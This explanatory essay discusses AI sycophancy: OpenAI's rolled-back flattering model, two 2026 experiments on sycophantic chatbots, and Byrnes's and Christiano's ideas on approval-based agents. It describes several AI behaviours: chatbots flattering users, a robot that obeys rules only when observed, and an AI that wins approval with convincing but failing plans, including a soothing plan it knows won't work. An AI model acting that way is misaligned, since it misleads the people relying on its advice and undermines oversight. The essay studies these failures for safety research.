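Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and a week later said this was the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when user trials look good.

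The users liked the model in the trial, so even a perfect predictor of their ratings would have favoured releasing it. The testers spent much longer with the model and came closer to noticing the fault, which gives some support to Christiano's preference for considered judgements, although their doubts were vague. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because the update combined many changes. The company also called its explanation an early assessment.

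OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could help when people come to regret bad advice, as buyers did in the experiments with hindsight ratings, but it helps less when people stay satisfied with it.

### Three weeks of agreeable advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people long enough to see whether they stayed satisfied. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

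Over three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. But they were less satisfied with their social contact in real life, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. That difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure only as exploratory. People with the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with others, but they had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them.

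In a separate test, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a style is unlikely to be enough to prevent the harm.

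An experiment from the same month suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither, before making their final choice.

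The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect, but it still didn't make choices more extreme than having no chatbot did. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

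The effects on users most likely differed because the studies involved different kinds of problems. Someone deciding how to invest can use facts and overlooked arguments even when they come with flattery, but someone who wants to know whether they were unfair to a friend gets less from a chatbot that leaves out the friend's side. The studies also made different comparisons, since Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect of having a chatbot at all, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that withheld its agreement.

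The results on what users prefer may be compatible too. Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from their neutral chatbot, so it was probably less warm than most commercial models, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann started from a typical model and made it more flattering. People may like agreement only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are already close to the level users like best. If so, training on ratings would stop increasing agreement at that level, which could still be too high for someone who asks about a quarrel. None of the three studies had people think for hours before rating an answer, so they are evidence about quick approval, not the considered approval Christiano wanted.

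### Pride when nobody is watching

People want approval too, and most of them don't spend their lives tricking others into giving it. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) explains this by what he calls approval reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system. When he is with someone he calls Zoe, he feels good if she seems to feel good while paying attention to him, and bad if she seems to feel bad. The effect then spreads to situations where Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think.

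Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day, leads people to take pride in following rules when nobody is watching, and helps them carry out long plans. In Byrnes's view, someone who saves for three months to buy a car is rewarded from the start, even if the saving seems like something unpleasant endured for a later reward. The saver is already proud of the plan and is telling friends about it, or imagining doing so.

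Suppose a robot gets its reward from an engineer, who secretly presses a button whenever she notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following rules, which gives it no reason to follow them when she leaves the room. The engineer can reward only the behaviour she sees, whereas approval reward responds to a person's own thoughts. Considering a lie can therefore feel bad before anyone else could find out about it.

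Arthur has something in common with both. Under Christiano's decision rule, an imagined Hugh who understands the situation will object if Arthur breaks a rule, even if the real Hugh would never find out. But the imagined Hugh rates the action, not Arthur's reason for taking it. If Arthur instead learns from ratings of what the real Hugh happens to notice, Arthur is much closer to the robot.

Byrnes tests the idea on himself. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, which could mean that only the risk of discovery keeps him honest. An AI with only that motive would have no reason to be honest if it were powerful enough never to be caught. But he notices that he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that publicly annoying someone hardly bothers him if he is sure he's right. He concludes that he cares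 about being honest and correct, not just about how others react, though one person's introspection can't settle the question. A reader of the 2026 post replied that being sure he is right may include an expectation that others will eventually agree, in which case their approval still matters to him.

### Convincing and correct

An agent that aims only for a high rating will try to convince its overseer, and an answer can be convincing without being correct. Byrnes's example is an AI that developers ask for a plan to make superintelligent AI safe. Experts in the field often disagree with each other, so at least some of them must have found wrong plans convincing.

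Suppose Hugh would rate 100 plans at 0.9 after an afternoon's thought, and only five of them would work. Arthur can predict all 100 ratings perfectly and still have no reason to pick one of the five. If it picks at random, it has a 95% chance of recommending a plan that fails. This problem comes from the limits of Hugh's judgement, and it can arise even if nobody misleads him. It disappears when he can check the answer, as when the answer is a program he can run. One voice in a dialogue that Byrnes writes with himself makes that point, and the other doubts that any task people can check would be enough to protect the world from a dangerous AI.

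Byrnes doubts that giving the machine a human-like approval drive would solve the problem. Approval from Hugh could teach an AI to be honest or only to seem honest. Byrnes thinks the second is easier to learn, because Hugh expressed approval on every occasion when he approved, but some of those occasions may not have involved honesty. An AI that took pride in being helpful, as most people understand the word, could also become sycophantic, because people don't usually call it helpful to keep pressing a disagreement after being asked to drop it.

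Byrnes would rather have the AI enjoy understanding things and dislike being confused. He thinks this is how he came to take pride in honesty, and he describes the result as a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He doesn't know how to build such an AI and expects the plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less. All of this concerns a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. Current language models show some signs of approval reward, which they pick up by imitating people. Byrnes takes no position on whether those signs would last in more powerful models.

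One reader asked whether an AI with approval reward might alter its own mind or find clever ways to fool people. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns" about this but no proof that the idea must fail. Another reader reported deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character. They said they had been unhealthily selfless before the switch, and afterwards began to feel proud of acts that benefited themselves. They also said that the deaths of loved ones had hardly affected them since. This is a single anonymous report, but an AI that can edit itself could presumably make such a switch more easily than a person.

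In the comments on *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, one reader asked what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval drifted away from what is really good. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for making AI safe. He said he was studying pride because some people act on it even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it, so brains must have some way of producing such behaviour. Another commenter wondered whether an AI might come to want the approval of other AIs rather than of people.

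A reader of the 2026 post proposed making AI averse to risk, so that it would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes objected that this could make its advice worse. Say the AI earns $500 if people accept its plan for preventing a later disaster. They are certain to accept a soothing plan that won't work, but have a 40% chance of rejecting an honest one. The same risk aversion that keeps the AI from rebelling would then lead it to propose the soothing plan. The reader agreed that this was a flaw, and suggested letting a trusted AI carry out its plans without having to persuade anyone first. Byrnes replied that such an AI would already be out of human control.
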